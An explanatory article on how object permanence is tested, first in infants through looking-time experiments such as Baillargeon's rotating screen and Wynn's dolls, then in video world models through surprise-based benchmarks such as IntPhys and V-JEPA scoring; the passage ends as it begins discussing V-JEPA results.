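# Object permanence tests for video and world models: do they track what they cannot see?

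## What does it mean for a video model to track something it cannot see?

When a ball rolls behind a screen, most people expect it to come out at the far side. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the expectation that an object continues to exist, somewhere definite, while it is out of view. They test infants for it by hiding an object and then showing either a possible or an impossible outcome. Computer scientists now run similar tests on world models, which are learned systems that predict how an environment will unfold. Most of the models tested learn from video. Such a model can produce a convincing next frame of the screen and the table without keeping any record of the ball, and researchers use the tests to find out whether it keeps one.

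The answer matters when a machine plans with a world model, because plans often depend on things out of view. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of a hand that has closed over a coin and still holds it.

An observation is what the model receives at a given moment, usually one video frame. The latent state consists of the facts about the scene that affect what happens next, whether or not the current frame shows them. For the ball, these are its position and speed. Occlusion occurs when a screen, a container, darkness or a camera turning away hides an object. The reveal is the moment the hidden region comes back into view.

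*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this in the usual notation for an agent that cannot see everything. The world has a state $s_t$ at time $t$, which changes according to a rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the agent's action. The state produces an observation $o_t$ according to a second rule, $p(o_t \mid s_t)$, and the agent receives only the observations. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a video as a partial and lossy trace of the world, so different states may produce indistinguishable frames. For example, a screen with a ball behind it looks the same as a screen with nothing behind it, and a model can distinguish them only by using earlier frames.

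### Four kinds of video model

The models in the tests differ in what they predict and in how training penalizes their errors.

V-JEPA predicts internal features, which are long lists of numbers that a network computes from video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the second version on more than a million hours of internet video. An encoder network computes features from the visible patches of a clip, and a predictor network infers the features of patches that the researchers removed. The training loss is the absolute difference between the inferred features and those that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full video. The model never generates an image, which its designers consider an advantage because it can learn the path of a moving object without predicting the position of every blade of grass.

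*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) removed 90 to 95% of each clip and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels, with squared error as the loss. It removed the same patches from every frame, because with scattered gaps the network could often copy a missing patch from the frame before or after.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which NVIDIA describes in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), predicts video the way a language model predicts text. The system converts a video into a sequence of integers, called tokens, from a vocabulary of 64,000, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

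A diffusion model is trained to recover real video clips from copies with random noise added. To generate a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Some models on the Cosmos platform work this way, as do video generators such as Sora.

None of these systems has a built-in place to store the ball's position. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls most current video models "stateless" for this reason. An older line of world models updates a compact internal state with every new frame, while a stateless video model works directly from a window of past frames, which serve as its state. As long as that window still contains the frames in which the ball went behind the screen, the model has the information it needs to track the ball, but whether it uses that information is an open question.

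### What an ideal observer would keep

Probability theory has a precise account of what there is to keep. The belief state is the probability of each possible latent state, given every observation so far:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

"Belief" is a technical word here for a probability distribution and implies nothing about a mind. When a new frame arrives, the update has two steps. The observer first moves the old probabilities forward according to how the world changes, then multiplies each by the probability that the state in question would have produced the new frame, and rescales so that the total is one:

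$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{p(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} p(o_{t+1} \mid s'') \sum_s p(s'' \mid s)\, b_t(s)}$$

(For an agent that acts, the action joins the conditions in the motion rule.)

Suppose the ball has gone behind the screen, and the observer thinks it is still rolling with probability 0.8 and has stopped with probability 0.2. In one time step, a rolling ball comes out at the far side with probability 0.5, stops with probability 0.1, and keeps rolling behind the screen with probability 0.4. A stopped ball stays where it is. The next frame shows the screen and no ball.

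| Where the ball is | Before | After the motion step | After a frame with no ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling behind the screen | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Stopped behind the screen | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Out at the far side | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The frame rules out the last row, because a ball at the far side would be visible. The remaining 0.32 and 0.28 add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives the final column. The probability that the ball has stopped rises from 0.20 to 0.47, even though the frames before and after this step could be identical in every pixel. The table builds in object permanence by having no row for a ball that has ceased to exist, so all of the probability is divided among rows in which the ball still exists.

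The belief state is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that it captures everything in the past that is useful for choosing an action. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* gives this standard result. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates it to include the prediction of future observations, provided the observer knows the rules of the world. Kim also lists occlusion among the tests needed to check for a belief state, since a model can recognize everything in the current frame, or predict a fraction of a second ahead, without estimating any hidden state.

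A model tracks a hidden object to the extent that its predictions depend on the earlier frames in the same way the belief state does. It may do this by carrying a summary forward or by looking back at stored frames when needed.

### When predicting frames rewards tracking

These models learn to predict missing or future parts of videos. Nobody trains them to compute belief states, so whether training encourages them to track what they cannot see depends on the videos.

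In each training clip, a coin is under one of two identical cups, and someone shuffles the cups in full view. In a fraction $q$ of the clips, they lift one cup at the end, and in the rest they leave both down. The coin is equally likely to start under either cup, and the shuffle does not depend on where it is.

Until the reveal, a model that has followed the coin and a model that has ignored it can predict every frame equally well. At the reveal they part. The model that followed the coin gives probability 1 to the correct picture, at a cost of $-\ln 1 = 0$. The other can do no better than one half for each picture, which costs $-\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm, and $\ln 2$ nats is one bit.) Averaged over all clips, tracking saves

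$$q \ln 2 \text{ nats per clip.}$$

If one clip in ten includes a reveal, tracking the hidden object lowers the loss by an average of 0.069 nats per clip, and with no reveals it doesn't lower the loss at all. Partial tracking also helps. A model that picks the right cup 90% of the time, and gives its choice a probability of 0.9, lowers its loss by an average of about 0.37 nats per reveal, a little over half the reduction from perfect tracking.

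These quantities are small compared with the rest of the task. Cosmos-Predict1-4B represents a training clip as 12,800 tokens, and a blind guess at a single token from its vocabulary has an expected loss of about 11 nats. Even if every clip ended with a reveal, knowing the coin's location would reduce the loss per clip by only about a sixteenth of that amount. The coin covers several tokens, but this doesn't increase the reduction, because the first token to show the coin reveals its location. A model with limited capacity could therefore learn a great deal about wood grain before it learned anything about the coin.

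Other losses change both the units and what an uncertain model should output. Under a squared error, the best prediction is an average over the possibilities, so a pixel model that has lost track of the coin should draw a half-transparent coin. Under an absolute error, which V-JEPA uses, the best prediction for each feature is the median. With two possible outcomes, the median is the more likely one, so an ideal predictor would produce the same output at 60% confidence as at 99%. Any attempt to infer a degree of belief from such a model's output has to account for this.

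Researchers have built this cup game, or something close to it, several times. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) uses it to test models that answer questions about videos. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) trains on a version with five cups and up to 16 swaps. To compensate for the weak reward, it weights errors in the time steps after the cue to answer twenty times as heavily as other errors. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) uses a puzzle cube with three faces in view. The puzzle's own turns hide stickers and later reveal them, so the correct next frame depends on colors that only earlier frames showed. A matching set of videos shows all six faces, so the model doesn't have to remember hidden colors.

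A model trained only to predict the next step can still have reason to keep information that will matter much later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why with a simple process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. An observer who joins midway and sees 01 knows that the next digit is random. An observer who sees 10 cannot tell which of two positions in the cycle the process has reached, and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two situations call for the same prediction now but different predictions one step later: after 01 the digit after next is certainly 0, while after 10 it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A model that merged the two situations would therefore predict less accurately at the following step. The same is true of the shuffled cups, except that the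 loss of accuracy comes later.

### What no prediction loss can teach

At $q = 0$, a model gains nothing by following the coin. More generally, if two hidden states give exactly the same probabilities for all future observations, a model that tells them apart cannot achieve a lower loss than one that doesn't, even with more data or a larger network. This is because the best prediction depends only on those probabilities.

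*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes the limit using a concept from the theory of optimal prediction. Two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that can follow. To predict optimally, a model needs to learn only the causal state, which can be coarser than the true state of the world but never finer. For example, in a version of the board game Othello where tokens never flip, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, so a token's square determines its color. No game shows what would follow if a token on that square had the other color, so a model trained on these games does not need to represent color separately.

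The limit is narrower than it may sound. "Observation" covers any visible consequence of the hidden object, so a bulge in a cloth or a cup that slides more heavily would count as a reveal. The limit also applies only to what training forces a model to learn, and a model may well learn more. Ordinary video shows drawers opening and hands unclenching, and what a model learns from them could carry over to cups that nobody lifts, though experiments would have to test whether it does.

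Brodjian and colleagues also describe a way to make prediction more demanding. If the camera may turn in any direction, two histories are equivalent only when they lead to the same future for every possible turn, so fewer histories count as equivalent. In their small simulated world of moving discs, they made the model fix its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. The state was then easier to set from the true positions of the discs, but only when the model could not reread earlier frames. A model with access to its whole history can retrieve the information it needs after it receives the viewpoint. For the same reason, a stateless video model might pass a tracking test without maintaining a representation of the hidden object from frame to frame.

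*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a related limit. When a hidden current pushes a boat, one may want to know where the boat would have gone under different steering but in the same current. A model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer this on its own, whatever its data or capacity, because each recording shows one choice of steering and one outcome. (The paper goes on to show that a mild assumption about the physics is often enough to fill the gap.)

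Predicting pixels and tracking the state are therefore compatible. When hidden facts come back into view, predicting well requires tracking them, and Shai and colleagues found belief states inside small networks trained only to predict the next token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same structure appears in recurrent networks, which have a different design. Those experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They make it plausible that a video model could learn to track a ball, but they don't show whether any existing model does.

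### Three ways to build a matched pair

A single clip seldom shows whether a model is tracking a hidden object, because the model can often produce the right ending for the wrong reason. Researchers therefore use matched pairs of clips that differ only in one fact, such as whether a hidden ball is still there. The three main ways to arrange these pairs test different things.

Some tests use two clips with the **same history but different outcomes**. The same ball disappears in the same way in both, and the clips differ only in what the reveal shows. Most of the infant experiments take this form, and Xie and Alanwar apply it to models. In one of their worlds the ball continues along its path inside a hidden band, and in the other it vanishes, while every pixel outside the band is identical. Until the reveal, the model receives the same evidence in both worlds, so even a perfect observer could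 not tell them apart. The model therefore makes a single prediction, and the experimenter checks which ending is closer to it.

The result thus measures what the model expects, and what is reasonable to expect depends on the training data. In film, objects often vanish at cuts. NVIDIA split its training videos at every change of shot so that the Cosmos models would learn physically plausible transitions instead of edited ones. A model trained on unsplit film might assign some probability to the ball vanishing, which would be reasonable given its data. A test that marks "the ball is still there" as correct scores the model against the physical world rather than its training data.

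Another kind of test gives the model different past frames but the same current view. Xie and Alanwar took real footage of hands that close and reopen and added a coin to the open palm. In one version the coin is there when the hand closes, in another it disappears 0.8 seconds before, and in a third it never appears. The closed hand looks the same each time, so a model that relies on the current frame alone must make the same prediction for all three. To predict each outcome correctly, it must use the earlier frames. This tests memory more directly than the vanishing ball does, because the earlier frames show whether the coin was in the hand when it closed. The editing must be careful, since any trace of the coin left in the later frames would reveal the answer.

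*State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a hidden fact, once given to a video generator, changes the video it produces. The model receives a starting picture, an action such as opening a locked chest, and, separately, a fact the picture doesn't show, such as whether the player has a key. Each of the benchmark's 50 pairs uses the same picture and action with two different values of the hidden fact, and Zhang and colleagues checked every starting picture for details that might reveal the value. They give credit only when both videos end correctly, so a model that shows the chest opening in both, or staying shut in both, gets none. Because the model is given the hidden fact and doesn't have to notice or remember anything, success is little evidence that it could have followed the key by watching.

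## What did the infant experiments show, and how far can looking times be trusted?

When the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months did not lift the cloth, although they could pull cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for a young infant an object out of sight no longer exists, and that object permanence develops slowly as infants act on things. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) summarizes his six-stage account. Infants begin to search for hidden objects in the fourth stage. In the fifth, they can follow an object that they see moved from one hiding place to another, and in the sixth they can allow for moves they did not see.

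Piaget knew that infants of a few months look further along the path of a moving object they have lost sight of, and stretch out an arm after something they have dropped. This seemed to suggest that they know the object still exists, but he thought they were only continuing an action they had already begun, which requires no idea of the object. He was persuaded by the fact that younger infants try nothing else when the action fails, whereas a nine-month-old who has lost a ball behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or feel behind it.

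Infants who fail to search might know where the toy is but be unable to get it. Searching takes two coordinated actions, one on the cloth and one on the toy, and infants only begin to combine actions like this at about nine months. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried tests that didn't require searching, such as checking whether infants' eyes anticipated an object's return from behind a screen. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reports that later researchers found flaws in these experiments and failed to repeat some of the results. Piaget's reply would have applied even without these problems, because following an object with the eyes is also an action that an infant might simply continue.

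### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman wanted a test that did not involve infants continuing an action. They based their test on habituation, a standard method in which researchers show an infant the same thing until the infant loses interest, then change something and see whether interest returns.

They tested 21 infants with an average age of 5 months and 12 days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen, hinged to the floor of a small stage, swing through 180 degrees like a drawbridge and then back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The trials continued until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials fell to half that of the first three, which took about seven trials.

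The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, where the infant could see it while the screen lay flat. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box had been, then came back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters did this by using a one-way mirror and a switch of lights to replace the stage with an identical one that had no box. Infants saw the two events alternately, up to three times each, and about half saw the impossible one first. The observers who timed the looks could not see the stage.

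An infant who had forgotten the box should find the 120-degree movement more interesting because it was new, while one who remembered the box should be surprised by the familiar 180-degree movement, which the box should have blocked. Infants looked longer at this impossible event in all three pairs of trials (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment, 22 other infants saw the same two movements with the box beside the screen's path. They had no overall preference, though those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials.

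Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to keep existing, stay in the same place, and block a solid screen. Infants need all three expectations to pass the test, so a failure would not have shown which one was missing.

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants, using a 112-degree rotation for the possible event and a control condition with no box.

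| Infants | Full rotation (seconds) | Shorter rotation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box, quick to habituate | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box, slow to habituate | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The 3½-month-olds showed no effect as a group. Baillargeon noticed the difference between quick and slow habituators only after seeing the data, which is a weak basis for a claim, so she tested 24 more infants with a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box. She found the same difference. The quick habituators looked for 22.0 seconds at the impossible event and 14.2 seconds at the possible one, while the slow habituators again showed no reliable difference.

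### Ramps, walls and hidden dolls

In a 1986 study, Baillargeon showed 6- and 8-month-olds a toy car that rolled down a ramp, passed behind a screen and came out the other side. Before each test run, she raised the screen to show a box, which stood either on the car's track or behind it, and then lowered the screen. The car came out in both cases, and infants looked longer when the box had been on the track. Once the screen was down, the two events looked the same, so the infants must have remembered where the box was.

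Spelke's group rolled a ball behind a screen toward a wall, then raised the screen to show infants the ball resting either against the near side of the wall or beyond it. Infants looked longer when the ball was beyond the wall (Perez and Feigenson, 2022), and Margoni and colleagues report that infants of 2½ months already did so. In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) concluded that early reasoning about objects respects continuity (an object moves along a connected path) and solidity (it doesn't pass through other objects), but not gravity or inertia. A young infant may therefore expect a hidden ball to still be somewhere it could have reached, but not expect it to keep rolling in a straight line. In *Object individuation in young infants*, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) distinguish three things an infant might know about a hidden object: that it still exists,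 that it keeps its features and position, and that it still obeys the same physical regularities as visible objects.

Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments put more than one object behind the screen. Wynn told Education Week (1992) that five-month-olds saw a hand place a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage. A screen then hid the doll, and the hand added a second one behind it. When the screen came down, the infants saw either two dolls or one. Another group started with two dolls and saw the hand take one away. The first experiment had 32 infants in two equal groups, according to India Environment Portal's *And now calculating babies*, and both groups looked longer at the wrong number of dolls.

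Wynn took this as evidence of simple arithmetic. Later work by Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Spelke cast doubt on that. Science News' *Numbers in Mind* describes a version with Lego toys in which six-month-olds reacted to a change in the toys' total area but not to a change in their number. This doubt matters little for object permanence, because an infant who tracks the total amount of toy behind a screen is still tracking something hidden.

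A more important objection is that infants who simply prefer to look at what they saw at the start would give the same results without remembering the hidden dolls. In Wynn's experiments, the wrong answer is always the number of dolls infants saw first, which is one in the addition and two in the subtraction. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks proposed this explanation, along with a tendency to look longer at larger numbers of objects. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, found it plausible but far from established, and pointed out that many independent laboratories had replicated Wynn's result. However, replications with the same design have the same weakness. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, reproduced the effect when they used Wynn's statistical method, but a fuller analysis showed that boys and girls behaved differently and that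 the boys did not show the pattern Wynn would have predicted.

### Novelty, familiarity and motion

The rotating screen has a similar problem. Infants usually prefer to look at what is new, but they often prefer something familiar if they haven't finished taking it in. The impossible event repeats the rotation from habituation, so an infant still taking in that rotation would look longer at the impossible event whether or not they expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

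Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, built a model to separate the two explanations. Looking time starts from a general level $L$. It goes up by $C_S$ if the screen's rotation differs from the one in habituation, and down by $C_S$ if it doesn't. A second term, $C_B$, does the same for the presence of the box, and a third, $P$, raises looking at an impossible event and lowers it at a possible one. For infants habituated to the full rotation without a box, as in 1985, the expected difference is

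$$\text{looking}_{\text{impossible}} - \text{looking}_{\text{possible}} = 2P - 2C_S.$$

A positive difference could thus come from surprise (a positive $P$) or from a preference for the familiar rotation (a negative $C_S$), and the original test events do not distinguish between the two. If another group habituates to the possible event instead, the difference becomes $2P + 2C_S$, so only the familiarity effect changes sign.

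Bogartz and colleagues tested 36 infants this way, in three groups of 12. The group in the original arrangement looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and the possible one for 18.7. This was the reverse of the 1985 result, but the difference was not significant. Infants habituated to the possible event looked at the impossible one for 18.9 seconds and the possible one for 10.4. Both groups looked longer at the rotation that was new to them, and including $P$ in the model did not improve its fit (p = 0.92). In a second experiment, infants given three familiarization trials were more likely than those given seven to prefer the familiar rotation.

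This is serious evidence against the 1985 interpretation, but it comes from small groups that saw each test event only once. The analysis also classified each infant as preferring novelty or familiarity based on the same test trials it was meant to explain. An infant in the original arrangement who stared at the impossible event out of surprise could therefore count as preferring the familiar rotation.

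Susan Rivera and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 1999, that infants look longer at a 180-degree rotation than a 120-degree one because it has more motion. The evidence for this is weak. Baillargeon's 4½-month-olds did not prefer the longer rotation when there was no box. Bogartz and colleagues, who also rejected Baillargeon's interpretation, found almost identical total looking times during habituation to the full rotation without a box (244 seconds) and the shorter rotation with one (243 seconds).

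Margoni and colleagues reply to the familiarity account, which Cara Cashon and Cohen also put forward in 2000. Baillargeon co-wrote the review, which openly favors the view that infants have expectations. One of its arguments is that quick habituators, who had presumably taken in the screen's motion best, should on that account have preferred the new rotation, but they looked longer at the impossible one. This isn't decisive, because quick habituators had fewer trials and spent less time looking (about 181 seconds against 255), and the critics say less exposure produces a preference for the familiar. A stronger argument is that infants also react to violations in experiments with no habituation trials.

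The most informative evidence comes from changing what the infant knows while keeping the odd event the same. Baillargeon and Marcia Graber (1987) showed 5½-month-olds a tall toy rabbit that passed behind a screen with a high window and did not appear in the window. Infants looked longer at this than at the same trip made by a rabbit too short to reach the window. Richard Bogartz and colleagues suggested in 1997 that infants watched only a strip of the screen at the height of the rabbit's face, so they noticed the window only with the tall rabbit. Margoni and colleagues think this unlikely, because the window was about seven times the size of the face. In another condition, infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. The difference in looking time then disappeared, as expected if infants had inferred that one rabbit went in and a different one came out.

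The psychologist Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that strange events may produce only a vague unease in infants. In a later experiment, six-month-olds were surprised when a box vanished from behind one of two screens if they knew the box was inert, but not if they had seen it move by itself. Vague unease at the box's disappearance would have occurred in both cases.

### What the combined studies show

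Spelke (2001) wrote that the question of how babies represent hidden objects had still "not been answered definitively". Since then, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, have combined 76 experiments on 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. The standardized effect was 0.29 standard deviations. If looking times followed two overlapping bell curves, a randomly chosen look at an unexpected event would be longer than a randomly chosen look at an expected one about 58% of the time. Although the effect is real on average, we can infer little from it about any single infant.

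Kunin and colleagues found mixed signs that journals had favored positive results. Two corrections for this bias lowered the effect to 0.17 and 0.23, both still above zero. In the retest by Bogartz and colleagues, averaging the differences in the first two groups cancels the familiarity term and leaves infants looking about 1.8 seconds longer at the impossible event. That difference is close to the average across the 76 experiments, and far too small to detect reliably with 24 infants.

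The same data allow a test of the familiarity account. Kunin and colleagues also found that infants looked longer at an expected but visually new event than at the last habituation trial, so infants in these experiments generally preferred what was new. Infants who habituated faster showed a stronger preference for visual novelty, but they reacted to unexpected events no differently from slower infants. If longer looks at unexpected events came from unfinished processing, the infants who had habituated least should have shown the largest effect, but they did not.

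The analysis does not settle the debate over the rotating-screen experiment, because it does not include that 1985 study and many of the experiments it does include are about the goals of people or animated characters. It does make it hard to defend dismissing looking times in general, but researchers still disagree. Paulus (2022) argues that researchers should stop using the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it.

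### Why infants look but do not search

If five-month-olds know that the box is there, their failure to lift Piaget's cloth needs another explanation. Baillargeon and colleagues suggested in 1985 that infants this young cannot yet combine two actions to reach a goal. Two years later Baillargeon noted a problem with this explanation, because infants of three or four months will pull a chain to shake a toy attached to its other end.

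In 1997, Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested whether infants fail to retrieve hidden objects because they can't perform the necessary action. They taught seven-month-olds to bring a distant toy within reach, for example by pulling the towel under it. The infants did this more often when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque one hid it, although the action was the same. Munakata and colleagues proposed that representations of hidden objects vary in strength and grow stronger with experience, so a representation strong enough to affect looking may be too weak to guide a reach.

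Margoni and colleagues favor the explanation that young infants can keep a hidden object in mind and can carry out a two-step action, but lack the capacity to do both at once. Like the other account, this predicts that infants will succeed with a visible toy and fail with a hidden one, so the towel experiment cannot distinguish the two. Infants also reach for objects in the dark, which a textbook by Siegler cites as agreeing with the looking results. This finding cannot distinguish the accounts either, because darkness removes both the cover that the infant would have to lift and the sight of a screen where the toy used to be.

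Even after infants start to search for hidden objects, they make mistakes. An infant who has found a toy several times in one place will often search there again after watching someone hide it in another. Baillargeon and colleagues list possible causes, including poor memory for locations, interference from earlier trials and difficulty stopping a repeated action.

The gap persists well beyond infancy. Bruce Hood, Carey and Sandeep Prasada (2000) let two-year-olds watch a ball drop behind a screen, where a shelf would stop its fall. Asked to find the ball, the children tended to search below the shelf. Yet in a similar test by Spelke's group, four-month-olds had looked longer when a ball turned up below a shelf that should have stopped it. In a looking test, the infant only has to register that something is wrong with the outcome shown, whereas a child who searches has to work out the location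 before seeing it. Longer looking is therefore weak evidence that an infant could have predicted where the object was, or used that knowledge to act.

### Controls for later tests

Any test that borrows this method, including the versions for video models, needs the controls that came out of the disputes over the infant experiments. The most basic control keeps the striking visual feature but removes the violation, as Baillargeon and colleagues did by moving the box out of the screen's path. If the reaction stays, the hidden object did not cause it. Bogartz and colleagues also controlled for recent experience by making each event the familiar one for some of the subjects.

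A test also has to rule out real but shallow expectations. Baillargeon and colleagues raised this concern about one of Bower's experiments, in which infants distinguished an object that slid behind something from one that dissolved or imploded. Infants often see things pass behind other things and almost never see them dissolve, so they might know only how disappearances usually look. The two-rabbit condition suggests a way to test for this, which is to change a fact about what is hidden so that the same odd event becomes possible, then check that the surprise goes away.

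Researchers should also state in advance which event they predict will draw the stronger reaction. Otherwise, they could count a stronger reaction to either event as success. Margoni and colleagues discuss three experiments in which infants looked longer at the *expected* event or chose to watch it, and offer a separate explanation for each.

Margoni and colleagues argue that looking times can show only whether infants have an expectation. A difference in looking time that is twice as large doesn't mean that the violation was twice as surprising or the expectation twice as strong. An infant's failure to look longer is even harder to interpret, because the infant may not have perceived the event correctly. In one study, 4½-month-old girls noticed that an object had rolled through a hidden obstacle, but boys did not. Margoni and colleagues attribute this to the slower development of depth perception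 in boys, who could not tell whether the obstacle was in the object's path. With a layout that avoided this problem, both boys and girls noticed the violation at 2½ months.

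## How is the infant test given to a machine, and how do models score?

Researchers cannot time a video model's gaze, so they need another measure of its reaction to an impossible event. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) proposed prediction error in *IntPhys 2019*. A model that has learned how objects behave should predict a possible event fairly well, even in an unfamiliar scene, and do worse when something impossible happens. They used the error only to decide which clips are impossible. They did not grade models on it, because it depends on the video's resolution and because a model can predict where a ball will be and still get its texture wrong. Their benchmark, IntPhys, requires one plausibility score per clip, so it can compare systems of any design.

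### From prediction errors to a score

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, worked out a procedure for V-JEPA that later tests have adapted. It starts with a short window of the clip, which in their IntPhys tests was 16 frames, or about two seconds. The encoder computes features from the first $C$ frames, called the context, and the predictor infers the features of the $M$ frames that follow. A second encoder processes the whole window, and the researchers keep its features for those same $M$ frames. Surprise is the total absolute difference between the two sets of features:

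$$S_t = \lVert\, p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\rVert_1$$

Here $V_{t:t+C}$ is the context starting at frame $t$, $f$ is the first encoder, $p$ the predictor and $g$ the second encoder. For a model that predicts pixels, $g$ just returns the pixels. The window then moves forward two frames and the calculation repeats, which gives a curve of surprise over the clip. (Whether a high point on that curve has anything to do with the hidden object is a separate question.)

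Researchers average the surprise curve or take its maximum to get one number per clip. In pairwise scoring, the model is right if the impossible clip has higher surprise than its matched possible clip. Single-clip scoring also compares impossible clips with possible clips of other scenes, usually by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen impossible clip has higher surprise than a randomly chosen possible one.

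These invented values show how the two can disagree:

| Clip | Surprise in four windows | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scene, possible | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Plain scene, impossible | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Busy scene, possible | 0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Busy scene, impossible | 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

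The first average is written as a subtraction because pairwise scoring uses only the gap of 0.10 between the two plain clips. Scored by average surprise, the model gets both pairs right. It makes one error across scenes, because the impossible plain clip (0.30) has lower surprise than the possible busy one (0.45). With three of four comparisons correct, its single-clip score is 75%. Scored by maximum surprise, it gets all four right. But if a second ball rolled into view in both busy clips and caused a surprise of 0.90, their maxima would tie, while their averages would still differ.

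V-JEPA's actual values show the same pattern. In the object permanence clips of IntPhys, average surprise was only 0.0078 higher for the impossible clip than for its matched possible clip, on a base of about 0.56. The standard deviation from clip to clip was 0.012 to 0.016, so a difference that is reliable within pairs can easily disappear when comparing clips from different scenes.

### Two beginnings and two endings

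IntPhys groups its clips in fours. In the simplest permanence test, one or two objects stand on the floor, and a screen rises to hide them, then drops to show one or two objects.

| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts with one object** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Starts with two objects** | Impossible | Possible |

Each ending is possible after one beginning and impossible after the other, and the two possible clips together contain the same frames as the two impossible ones. This prevents a program from succeeding by judging frames without relating them to each other. Suppose a program scores the beginnings $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the endings $b_1$ and $b_2$, then adds the scores. The two possible clips total $a_1 + b_1 + a_2 + b_2$, and so do the two impossible ones. A program that only predicts crowded frames less accurately therefore has no advantage.

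A model could still identify the impossible clips by comparing the first and last frames if only those clips ended with a different number of objects than they started with. To prevent this, some IntPhys clips contain two violations that cancel out, such as an object that disappears behind one screen and reappears from behind the next. Riochet and colleagues suspect that people missed some of these violations because they checked only the start and end of the clip.

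The benchmark has separate blocks for object permanence, shape constancy (objects keep their shape) and continuity. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) points out that half of the impossible events happen in full view. Only the other half require a model to connect what was visible before the occlusion with what is visible afterwards.

The first baseline was a network that took two frames and predicted a map of the objects, screens and background five frames later. In pairwise scoring on permanence, it was wrong on 9% of visible violations and on 49% of hidden ones, where it did no better than guessing. Five frames last a third of a second, which is usually shorter than the occlusion, but a version that predicted 35 frames ahead was still wrong on 52% of hidden violations.

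Riochet and colleagues also had 540 people each rate 40 randomly chosen clips for plausibility. The single-clip errors, in percent, were as follows:

| Property | Baseline, visible | Baseline, hidden | People, visible | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 33 | 50 | 18 | 30 |
| Shape constancy | 40 | 50 | 22 | 30 |
| Continuity | 40 | 50 | 28 | 47 |

People were close to guessing on hidden breaks in continuity, so matching human performance there means little.

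### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested the first version of V-JEPA on IntPhys, *GRASP* (2023) and InfLevel-lab. *GRASP* uses simulated clips to cover eight properties, including gravity and inertia. Some of these properties overlap, since a ball that appears beyond a barrier could have either jumped there or passed through it. InfLevel-lab, which Baillargeon co-wrote, uses film of real objects to test permanence, gravity and solidity.

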